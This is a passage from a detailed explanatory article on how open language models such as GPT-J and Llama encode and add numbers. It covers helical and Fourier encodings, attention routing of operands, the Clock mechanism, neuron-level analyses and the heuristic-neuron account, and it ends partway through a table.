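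Neighbouring numbers are further apart on short circles than on long ones, but 17 and 27 have the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. If every circle has radius 1, 17 and 27 are 0.62 apart on the circle of period 100, as far as neighbouring numbers are on the circle of period 10. So the long circle only has to determine the tens digit, while the short ones determine the units. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that circles with longer periods were larger in GPT-J, which would partly offset the closeness of neighbouring numbers on them. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the same units digit as period 10, because an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7. This redundancy could protect the units digit against noise.

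To test the helix causally, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first operand, patched in an encoding of the right one, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer:

| What they patched in | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The operand's actual vector | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
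| A polynomial in *a* with nine terms | 3.09 |

Patching in the helix had 86% of the effect of patching in the whole vector, and the line contributed little of that effect. The polynomial, a smooth function of the number's value, did poorly, which is evidence against GPT-J adding two-digit numbers using their value alone. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect, and deleting the helix's directions did about as much damage as deleting the whole vector. The patching effects are increases in a score, so they don't show how often the patch changed the model's answer.

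The nine main directions of variation worked better than the helix when the task was to divide by 5 and round down, to multiply by 1.5, or to solve *x* − *a* = 0. This suggests that the models' encoding of numbers has further structure that the helix misses and that matters for those tasks.

### How far the accounts differ

The helix contains a line for the number's value. Its circle of period 10 is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit, because numbers with the same units digit, such as 7 and 17, have the same angle on it. The two descriptions seem to differ on the tens digit. Levy and Geva's circle for that digit has ten positions, one for each digit, so every number from 10 to 19 sits at 36°, while on the helix's circle of period 100 those numbers spread from 36° to 68.4°.

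But these would be hard to distinguish with a probe. If a number has tens digit *t* and units digit *u*, its angle on the circle of period 100 is 36*t* + 3.6*u* degrees. If a linear probe rotates that circle back by 16.2°, every number lies within 16.2° of 36*t* degrees. These reference angles are 36° apart, so the nearest one always gives the correct tens digit. A probe for tens digits could therefore be perfectly accurate on a noise-free helix that has no separate encoding of the tens digit.

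An experiment could still distinguish a helix from separate digit circles. Numbers at the ends of a decade, such as 19 and 20, are only 1.8° from the boundary between tens digits on the rotated circle. If the model uses a helix, the probe should misread their tens digits much more often than those of 14 or 15. There is no reason to expect this if the model uses separate digit circles.

The helix might also explain part of the low success rate of Levy and Geva's edits. Adding 5 changes an odd number to an even one, so moving 7 to 2 on the circle of period 10 would conflict with the number's position on the circle of period 2, which they didn't deliberately edit. But this can't explain all the failures, because the tens digit was the hardest to edit, and changing it by 5 changes the number by 50, which leaves its position on all three short circles the same.

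### What the models get wrong

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, an answer like 633 or 823 was more likely than 834. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, and often not the last one. If the model added values along a line with some noise, its wrong answers should instead cluster just above and below the right one.

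They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. It got 6% wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared positions on a number line, it should make far fewer errors on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 128.

This is good evidence against a model that relies on value alone, but it doesn't strongly favour digits over the helix. If the short circles determine the units and the model misreads the long one, the error is again a multiple of 10. Addition errors also don't depend only on the encoding, because a missed carry changes the answer by a multiple of 10 however the model encodes its operands. The comparison task has no carries, but it settles less than I would have expected because both accounts can produce errors in any digit.

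### The same waves in different models

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, starting with the vectors each model assigns to number tokens before the first layer. The pattern of which numbers lie close together was more similar across models than the same pattern for random tokens, and the 63 strongest frequencies were identical in every model. The exact figure means little because they chose the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, but agreement was much lower for random tokens at the same cutoff.

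The models share a geometry, but each can orient it differently in its own residual stream. Copying the vector for 17 from Llama 3 into Phi 4 would require first working out how the two sets of directions correspond. The comparison includes no models above 30 billion parameters, which leaves open whether the encoding changes in larger models.

They then built a probe that learns its own frequencies. For every number *r* from 0 to 999, it computes

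$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j (Wh)_j\, a_j \sin(f_j r + \phi_j)$$

and picks the number with the highest score. *Wh* is a linear projection of the activation, and each wave *j* has a learned amplitude *a*, frequency *f* and phase *φ*. On ordinary text about such things as recipes, medicine and dates, the probe usually recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time, including numbers absent from its training. So the models do hold precise values, and the earlier linear probes missed them because they looked for a single line.

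In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. Most studies of addition use only arithmetic prompts, so their probes may partly depend on the format of those prompts.

When a model answered wrongly, Štefánik and colleagues also steered its activation towards one that their probes decoded as the right answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, which is evidence that later layers use the wave-like encoding. It isn't a way to make models better at arithmetic, because the researchers had to supply the right answers themselves.

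The probe also works on other ordered concepts, such as months. When it was trained on all but one month at a time, it correctly identified the month left out in 11 of 12 cases in every model. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers using circular encodings, and reports that the model also uses it to count forward through the months.

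### Values that models encode but don't state

A model can encode numbers precisely and still answer wrongly, as DeepSeek V3 did in its failed sums of atomic numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to compare numbers written in different notations, with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models got between 50% and 70% right, where guessing would give 50%. They made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation. Linear probes on the same models' activations identified the larger number 93–99% of the time.

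Part of this gap exists because the probes were trained on the task, while the models had seen one example. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number, whatever the values were. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the seven models from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's training objective raised it to 95%, although Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with it.

Yuchi and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the models use the encoded comparison when they answer. A probe might also be doing some of the comparing itself.

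### The same answer from text and images

A model that accepts images can add 17 + 35 from typed text or from a picture of the problem. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma4-12B, an open Google model, encodes the answer the same way in both cases. They used addition and subtraction problems with numbers below 100, presented as text and as images. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find 22 directions at the last position that control the answer. Swapping the activations along these directions produced the predicted answer 69–86% of the time.

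They then used the directions from one combination in another. A recovery of 100% means the transferred directions worked as well as the ones learned for that task, and 0% means they worked no better than random directions.

| Transfer | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Between addition and subtraction, same kind of input | 77.3% |
| Between text and images, same operation | 53.2% |
| Between text and images, after a rotation | 71.8% |
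| Between text and images, after a rotation and a change of scale | 91.4% |

Text and images therefore share most of the geometry but use partly different directions. The encoded differences between numbers were also about a third smaller for images than for text.

Some of this similarity could arise just because the model is about to write the same digit. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so Juan and colleagues separated the 9 directions that determine the next digit from the 13 that don't. For two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping those 13 directions left the first digit unchanged but changed the second digit to the predicted one in 77.6% of cases. The model had evidently computed the second digit before writing the first.

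These results cast some doubt on whether all models encode numbers as waves. The 11 directions in Gemma that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23% of the causal effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because Štefánik and colleagues studied models that treat each number up to 999 as a single token, while Gemma uses one token per digit. Juan and colleagues also examined the answer just before the model outputs it, so their result doesn't rule out that Gemma encodes the operands as circles.

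### Separating a number from its role

The order of the operands doesn't matter in 36 + 59, but to compute 4 − 7 the model has to encode which number comes first as well as the numbers themselves. If it only added a vector for 4 to a vector for 7, the resulting vector would be the same as for 7 − 4.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested one solution with a method called DISCOVER. It gives each symbol one vector, the filler, and each place in the expression another, the role. It combines them with a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Suppose 3 is (1, 2), 8 is (3, 1), the first place is (1, 0) and the second place is (0, 1). Then the two orders give different tables:

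$$3 \text{ first, } 8 \text{ second: } \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad 8 \text{ first, } 3 \text{ second: } \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

For a whole expression, DISCOVER adds up these tables and converts the total into a vector the size of the model's own:

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The method fits the fillers *f*, the roles *r*, the matrix *W* and the constant *b* so that together they approximate the activations of the model under study. For arithmetic, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 with numbers from −9 to 9. When they replaced the model's activations for each expression with these approximations in every layer, its accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

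They then edited single numbers. In −2 + 3 × −4, the role of the 3 specifies that it is the second number, has no minus sign in front of it and follows a plus sign. To change it to 8, they subtracted the vector for 3 in that role and added the vector for 8 in the same role:

$$h' = h - W(f_3 \otimes r) + W(f_8 \otimes r)$$

DISCOVER changes the encoded 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8. It assumes that later tokens also carry traces of the 3, so it edits those traces as well. If the edit works, the model's answer should change from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, as did swaps of two numbers within an expression. Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the average success rate was 90.3%.

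These vectors come from imitating activations, whereas DAS searches for successful edits, so they are less likely than the directions DAS finds to be dormant ones that happen to work. However, changing a number is a fairly easy test. Across the tasks, edits of this kind worked almost as well when McCoy and colleagues changed only the vector at the symbol's own position, which is close to typing a different number. Edits that moved a symbol to a new role worked much less well under this restriction, so the model seems to spread information about structure over several positions.

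In a harder test, McCoy and colleagues examined whether the model builds "3 as the second number" from a general 3 and a general second place. They left some combinations out of DISCOVER's training and had it predict them from their parts. Its predictions were well above chance for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. For arithmetic, the model may therefore store each digit in each place as a separate item, which is feasible with ten digits and few places. Noise could also have hidden a systematic encoding.

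DISCOVER also doesn't specify the structure of the vector for a digit such as 3. It learns a separate vector for each digit and makes no assumption about how these vectors relate, so they could lie on a line, on circles or on a helix.

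## How operands are brought together and added

After encoding 36 and 59 at their own positions, a model must bring them together to add them. It could add them at the position of 59, which can receive 36 through attention, and then send the total to the equals sign. It could also send both numbers to the equals sign and add them there. Experiments on open models mostly support the second route.

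### From the operands to the last position

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan outlined how transformer language models process operands, move them between layers and compute a result. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning in these models. Later studies have narrowed down when the operands move and how much movement a sum requires.

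Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, removed as much communication between positions as they could from Llama 3 8B without ruining its arithmetic. They first made every position wait, so that for a number of layers no position could use the particular numbers at other positions. To do this, they replaced the activation at each position with an average:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\left[h_t(x')\right]$$

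Here *h_t(x′)* is the activation at position *t* at the end of the waiting period, when the model processes the prompt *x′*. The average is over prompts of the same form with the same token *x_t* at that position. For the position of 59 in "36 + 59 =", these are prompts such as "12 + 59 =" and "80 + 59 =". The average still encodes that 59 is the second number in a sum, but it contains no information about 36. At the last position, which is the equals sign or a space after it, the average covers all the sums, so it contains no information about either operand.

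After the waiting period, only the last position could attend to the others. A few layers later it lost this access too and had to finish the calculation alone. (Every position could still attend to the marker that opens the text, because the model fails without it.)

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. On sums of three numbers, every position could do without information from the others in layers 0 to 14 with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when layer 15 was included. The last position then needed information from the others only in layers 15 and 16. With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that it could solve without them. For two-number sums, the share was 85.4% when they were written with symbols and 100% when they were written as "The sum of 36 and 59 is".

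The restricted model gets most sums right using only this route, but the full model might still use others. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore blocked the last position's attention to earlier tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking it at layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on every task they tried, and blocking it at layer 16 did so on all but two.

Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads, each of which moves information in its own way. The restricted model still solved 95.5% of three-number sums with 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 removed. Among the few important heads, one attended mainly to the first operand, one to the second and one to the third.

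The restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and Python code. For example, it solved 0.5% of problems of the form "John has 36 cookies. Jane has 59 cookies. Together they have", while the full model solved 99.8%. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs additional components to understand such prompts. It may gather each number at a later word, such as "cookies", a step the restrictions would block.

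Replacing the averages with any of four alternatives, such as running each token through the early layers on its own, left the restricted model unable to solve any of the sums. Mamidanna and colleagues think that the early layers do general work, such as identifying the prompt as a sum, which is preserved by the averages but lost with the alternatives.

In GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, another older model, the last position's access to the other positions could be delayed by only about 11 layers, and it then needed that access for seven or eight layers. Even then, the models solved only 64.7% and 62.0%, respectively, of the two-number sums they had solved before. Each number was a single token, so these results don't show how a model combines several digits into one operand.

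Other evidence suggests that attention brings operands to the last position. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) translated the activations at that position into the tokens they favoured. In 45–49% of queries, an operand became the top-ranked token after an attention step. Neither operand appeared among the top predictions after any MLP. In 64% of cases, the two operands didn't reach the top rank at the same step, which surprised the researchers because the model needs both. But an operand could be present without ranking first, or in a form that this readout misses.

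*Assign and Add* shows the next step more clearly in a small model. In the model's second attention layer, the equals sign attends strongly to the two operands. Linear probes can predict the model's answer just after the MLP that follows but not just before it, so the attention layer apparently delivers the operands and the MLP completes the addition.

### When the total appears

In a larger model, Yan trained separate probes on each layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, using the activations at the last position.

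| Information | When a readout could recover it |
|---|---|
| Whether the larger operand comes first, comes second, or both are equal | Nearly always by layer 14, on four-digit operands |
| Whether a column produces a carry | Accuracy rises from layer 14 and nears 100% by layer 19 |
| The total, out of ten candidates such as 500–509 | Accuracy jumps around layer 16 and nears 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the total | High accuracy after layer 28 |
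| The answer token itself, with the logit lens | First ranks top between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 |

The first row seems to conflict with the waiting experiment, because distinguishing 45 + 23 from 23 + 45 requires some information about both operands, and the last position has this before layer 15. But the model may move some operand information early that it doesn't need for the sum.

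The jump in the third row fits the waiting experiment well, because if the operands arrive in layers 15 and 16, the model can't have the total much before then. Yan interprets the later rows as further stages, in which the model forms the total, then works out its digits and finally prepares the output. The evidence for a separate digit stage is weak, though. Telling 503 from the other totals between 500 and 509 amounts to identifying its last digit, and the probes could do this from layer 19. Yan also trained the digit probes on only about 800 problems covering all three-digit totals, compared with about 3,200 for each group of ten totals, so the digit probes may have needed a stronger signal to succeed.

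Yan acknowledges that these results are only correlational, but they suggest that this model does the addition between layers 16 and 19.

### The Clock

In the Clock, a model adds numbers by adding their angles on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark based the Clock on a mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had described in small transformers trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around. On the circle of period 10, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. The number at 144° is 4, so the total ends in 4.

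Each circle solves its own version of the problem:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum after removing full turns | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

Because the helix encodes each angle as a cosine and a sine, the model has to work out the cosine and sine of the total from those of the operands. The angle-addition identities do this:

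$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 6, the cosine is −0.81 and the sine is −0.59. For 8, they are 0.31 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°.

The identities require multiplication. If attention only added the two points as vectors, the result would be (−0.50, −1.54), which points to 252°, the position of 7, halfway between 6 and 8. The MLP is a good candidate for the multiplication step because it can transform its input nonlinearly and so approximate the products.

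The products also make Yan's result more informative. A linear probe can't multiply the encodings of two operands, so it couldn't work out the last digit of their total if the last position held the operands only as points on circles. The probe's success from layer 19 therefore suggests that the model has done the addition by then.

The "Pizza" algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues found in some small transformers, gets from 252° to 144° another way. The vector sum points in the direction of the average angle, 252°, and doubling that angle gives 504°, which is equivalent to 144°. The algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, such as 2 and 7 on the circle of period 10, because their vectors cancel and leave no direction to double. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the Pizza algorithm as a reason for caution, since even very small models can add angles in more than one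 way.

### From circles to an answer

The model still has to turn positions on circles into a score for each possible answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives a formula for a small transformer that learned modular multiplication by converting it into addition. In the notation used here, the score of a candidate answer *c* is

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k A_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T_k}\right)$$

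where *A_k* is the weight of the circle with period *T_k*. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. For most wrong answers, the circles disagree and their contributions partly cancel.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why a model needs several circles. With one circle, the right answer gets the highest score, but its neighbours score almost as high. The table applies the formula to 6 + 8 with equal weights and the four periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark use:

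| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 15 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 19 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short circles rule out 15, but only the longest one separates 14 from 24, so the wrong answers that are hardest to rule out are those off by 10. The circles give 114 the same score as 14 because all four periods divide 100. A model that adds numbers up to 99 needs something else to tell these apart, such as the line in the helix or a longer circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's neurons affect the scores with a period of 200, and they suggest that this may help separate such answers.

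GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but sums with this error weren't significantly more likely than others to require a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model has trouble reading out the total, and they attribute the excess of low answers to its general tendency to give smaller numbers higher scores. The formula describes GPT-J only roughly, however, because individual neurons affect the scores in periodic patterns that are too complex for simple waves to describe well.

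They also tested whether the model could add along a line instead. They fitted a line to GPT-J's encodings of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an *R*² of 0.997. But when they added two positions along this line and picked the nearest number, they got less than 20% of totals below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Even small irregularities in the line can lead to the wrong number when neighbouring numbers are close together.

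### Evidence for the Clock in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide GPT-J's addition into four steps:

1. The model encodes each operand as a helix at its own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 use them to build a helix for the total.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with help from a few heads, turn this helix into scores for the answer tokens.

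For the second step, they patched in the outputs of selected attention heads from a run with the right operands. Patching 20 of the model's heads produced 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. Of those 20, 11 moved operands, 5 passed the total on to the output and 4 seemed to do some of both. The layers are also consistent with the waiting experiment, where GPT-J's best restricted version moved information in layers 9–16.

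The third and fourth steps depend mainly on MLPs. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching them all. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for the total fit the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and these MLPs influenced the answer mostly through later components. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affected the answer more directly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at single neurons. They kept about 1% of the model's neurons, 4,587 in all, and replaced the others with their average values. The model still solved 80% of the prompts. For each of these neurons, they fitted the input it receives on the sum *a* + *b* with a combination of lines and waves:

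$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

The coefficients *c* set the strength of each term, and *d* shifts each wave. With four periods, each neuron's fit uses 27 numbers. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance. The fits relied mostly on waves in *a* and *b* in layers 14–18 and mostly on waves in *a* + *b* in later layers, as expected if the earlier layers do the adding.

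This is good evidence about where GPT-J adds and what the inputs and outputs are, but weaker evidence about the method. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three models they studied form a helix for the total at the last position, which they take as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock. But a model that had looked up 95 in a table might also encode it as a helix, because that is how it encodes numbers generally. To settle the matter, they would need to isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines, which they couldn't do. They only hypothesize that the model uses the angle-addition identities.

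The helix for the total also had a weaker causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely, using questions that don't look like sums. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about days of the week and hours of the day. They compared these with plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

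The model encodes the months as a circle at the position of the month's name, but it does not seem to answer by moving around that circle. If it did, questions that pass December should be no harder than others. The model answered every question correctly when the total was at most 12, as in "four months after January", but only 55.0% of questions when the total was larger. Probes also could not reliably find a circle of months at the last position until layers 22–25, several layers after the model seems to have combined the two inputs.

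The model seems to do something less direct. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues used DAS to search for three kinds of subspace at the last position, which would contain the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February). They measured how often swapping each subspace between prompts produced the predicted answer:

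| Task | Starting point, before the layer 18 MLP | Offset, before the layer 18 MLP | Answer, after the layer 18 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For plain sums, the starting point and the offset are the first and second operands. Just after the MLP in layer 18, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the answer became easy to swap. This MLP therefore seems to combine two separate inputs. This agrees well with the earlier results for Llama 3 8B, where operands arrived in layers 15 and 16 and probes could read the total by layer 19.

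The two inputs reach the last position at different layers. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the entire vector at that position at layer 15, they changed only the offset 81% of the time. For example, patching from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" made the model answer Saturday, which is two days after Thursday. The day seems to arrive later, at about layer 17 or 18.

Plain sums are the exception in the table. Their answers are as easy to swap as those of the other tasks, but their operands are much harder to separate. The subspace was probably not too small, because 16 directions were enough to capture totals of up to 200. Feucht and colleagues describe the operands as more "fused". Keeping the operands separate may matter less for plain sums, since 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 have the same answer. If attention writes both operands along the same directions, a patch cannot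 replace one without changing the other.

### Swapping months and sums

If the model answers questions about months by adding, a total from a month question should also work in an addition problem, and vice versa. Feucht and colleagues tested both transfers by replacing the directions that encode the answer in either task, at the same layer and position.

They first patched from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months with arbitrary answers. With the patch at layer 18, the model tended to answer February. It gave the month predicted from the patched sum about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a patch. The success rate was at least 40% on each of the three tasks. Later layers can evidently take the total from an ordinary sum and convert it to a month, a day or an hour.

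They then patched from "six months after August" into plain sums, and the model answered 14. Patches like this never made the model name a month, and they produced the predicted total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The patched model also gave different answers for totals that lead to the same month. It answered 3 in one case and 15 in another, although both totals mean March. A model that had added the numbers on a circle of twelve months would have lost this difference.

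Feucht and colleagues also used this patch to study the model's wrong answers about months. The model often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", where the total is 30 and the answer is June. When they patched from wrongly answered questions into plain sums, the correct total appeared in 63% of cases. So in most of these failures, the model had added correctly but then converted the total to the wrong month. This also explains why it does much worse on totals above 12, which it can't convert simply by counting from January.

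Some answers were 100 too high. Patching from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 became the more likely answer. Feucht and colleagues call this an "echo" and suggest that the model doesn't track hundreds when it works with months, because the totals are always small. The circles they found support this explanation. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them, so the circles alone can't rule out 114 if a question about months leaves the hundreds unspecified.

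The results for weekdays are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 1, patching weekdays into plain sums gave answers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. In another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 gave the best results. English has no standard numbering of the days, so the model may not have learned a consistent one. The researchers don't claim to understand how it numbers them.

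### What the steering shows

The patches show that the tasks share a subspace for the total, but not that the total lies on circles. To test this, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to read the total's cosine and sine for each period, and used the probes' directions to steer the answers in all four tasks. For "four months after March", the total is 7. They moved the point on each circle to the angle for 6 and expected the model to answer June instead of July. On average over many prompts, this worked well for every task.

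But this experiment needed a steering factor of 10, which made each circle ten times its normal size. It shows that later layers can use these directions as a total when the signal is very strong, but not that the circles determine the answer at normal strength. Results also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Steering worked for most targets on the prompt about seven months after January, but largely failed on the one about three months after.

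The tenfold increase was probably needed because other directions still encoded the original total, and the new signal had to outweigh them. The patches between tasks avoided this problem by replacing a larger subspace with activations from a real prompt, at their normal size. This difference suggests that the circles are an important part of what later layers use, but not all of it. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, presents the steering as proof that the model computes with these circles, but concedes in a footnote that the story is "compelling, but incomplete", which seems closer to the truth. The best evidence for the mechanism as a whole comes from the patches and from experiments on individual neurons, neither of which needed amplified activations.

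### Twenty-eight neurons

An MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has a design that suits the angle-addition identities:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,h\right) W_{\text{down}}$$

Each neuron computes two numbers from the vector *h*, one using *W*_gate and the other using *W*_up. It passes the first through SiLU, a smooth function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by the second (⊙ denotes doing this separately for each neuron). The product scales the neuron's output direction, which is a row of *W*_down. GPT-J's simpler MLPs have no such multiplication built in.

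Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 that write the total. For each neuron, they measured the fraction of its output direction's length that lay inside the answer subspace for plain sums, and kept those above 0.4. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The same test on the other tasks found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

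They then tested the model's accuracy with different neurons switched off. For months, weekdays and hours, the figures are for offsets within one cycle:

| Task | Normal model | Only these 28 active in layer 18 | These 28 set to zero | Signs of these 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
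| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

The 28 neurons evidently make up most of their layer's useful contribution to all four tasks, and they are also important when the questions are worded differently. But they don't account for all of the model's addition. All the other layers remained active throughout, and without the 28 neurons the model still solved 24.1% of plain sums, compared with 0.5% by chance. Other layers may do part of the adding, or compensate when layer 18 fails.

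The selection probably also missed some neurons. Feucht and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye. When only the 28 selected neurons were active, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers. They suspect the missing neurons belong to longer circles.

The neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron in the group for period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and to seventeen hours after 16:00, because its response depends only on the operands' last digits. Each group writes to the circle with its own period. Each neuron in the group adds a vector in a fixed direction, with a length that depends on the operands, and the sum of these vectors gives roughly the right angle on the circle. For four hours after 18:00, the total is 22, so the groups for periods 5 and 10 both point to 2.

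One of the two neurons for period 2 responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd total, and the other when two even numbers add up to an even total. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two neurons, the model gave more probability to the neighbours of the right answer. The scoring formula predicts this, because the circle of period 2 separates every number from its neighbours.

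In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one input that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. For example, one neuron's first input is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Multiplying these inputs fits the angle-addition identities, which multiply a function of one operand by a function of the other. In plain sums, however, both inputs of all 28 neurons depend on both operands, so their products don't correspond to the terms of the identities in any simple way. The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds on circles is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the angle-addition identities to do so.

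Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, and they can't say whether others use the same mechanism. They also didn't determine how the later layers turn 14 into February, the step where most of the wrong months seem to arise.

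## Whether the model follows one procedure or many shortcuts

The experiments on GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B suggest that both models add with something close to a single procedure, which combines positions on a few circles. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, along with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Pythia-6.9B. They think these models have no algorithm for addition and instead use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules whose small effects together produce the right answer.

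### What a heuristic neuron does

They tested Llama 3 8B on all four basic operations, with prompts such as "226 – 68 =" and operands from 0 to 300, and used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. Addition needed only six attention heads, three of which are also used for the other operations. Of these three, one in layer 2 copies the operator to the last position, and two in layers 15 and 16 copy the operands, which fits the waiting experiment. From layer 16 on, the MLPs at the last position do most of the remaining computation.

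Each MLP neuron *n* writes a fixed output vector *v_n*, scaled by its activation *a_n*. Applying the logit lens to *v_n* gives the tokens that the neuron favours. Each neuron therefore has a condition that activates it and a set of tokens whose scores it raises. Nikankin and colleagues call it a heuristic neuron if the condition is a recognizable arithmetic pattern. They defined five types:

| Type | Example of a condition |
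|---|---|
| Range | The total is between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | The first operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The hundreds digit is 1 and the units digit is 2 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

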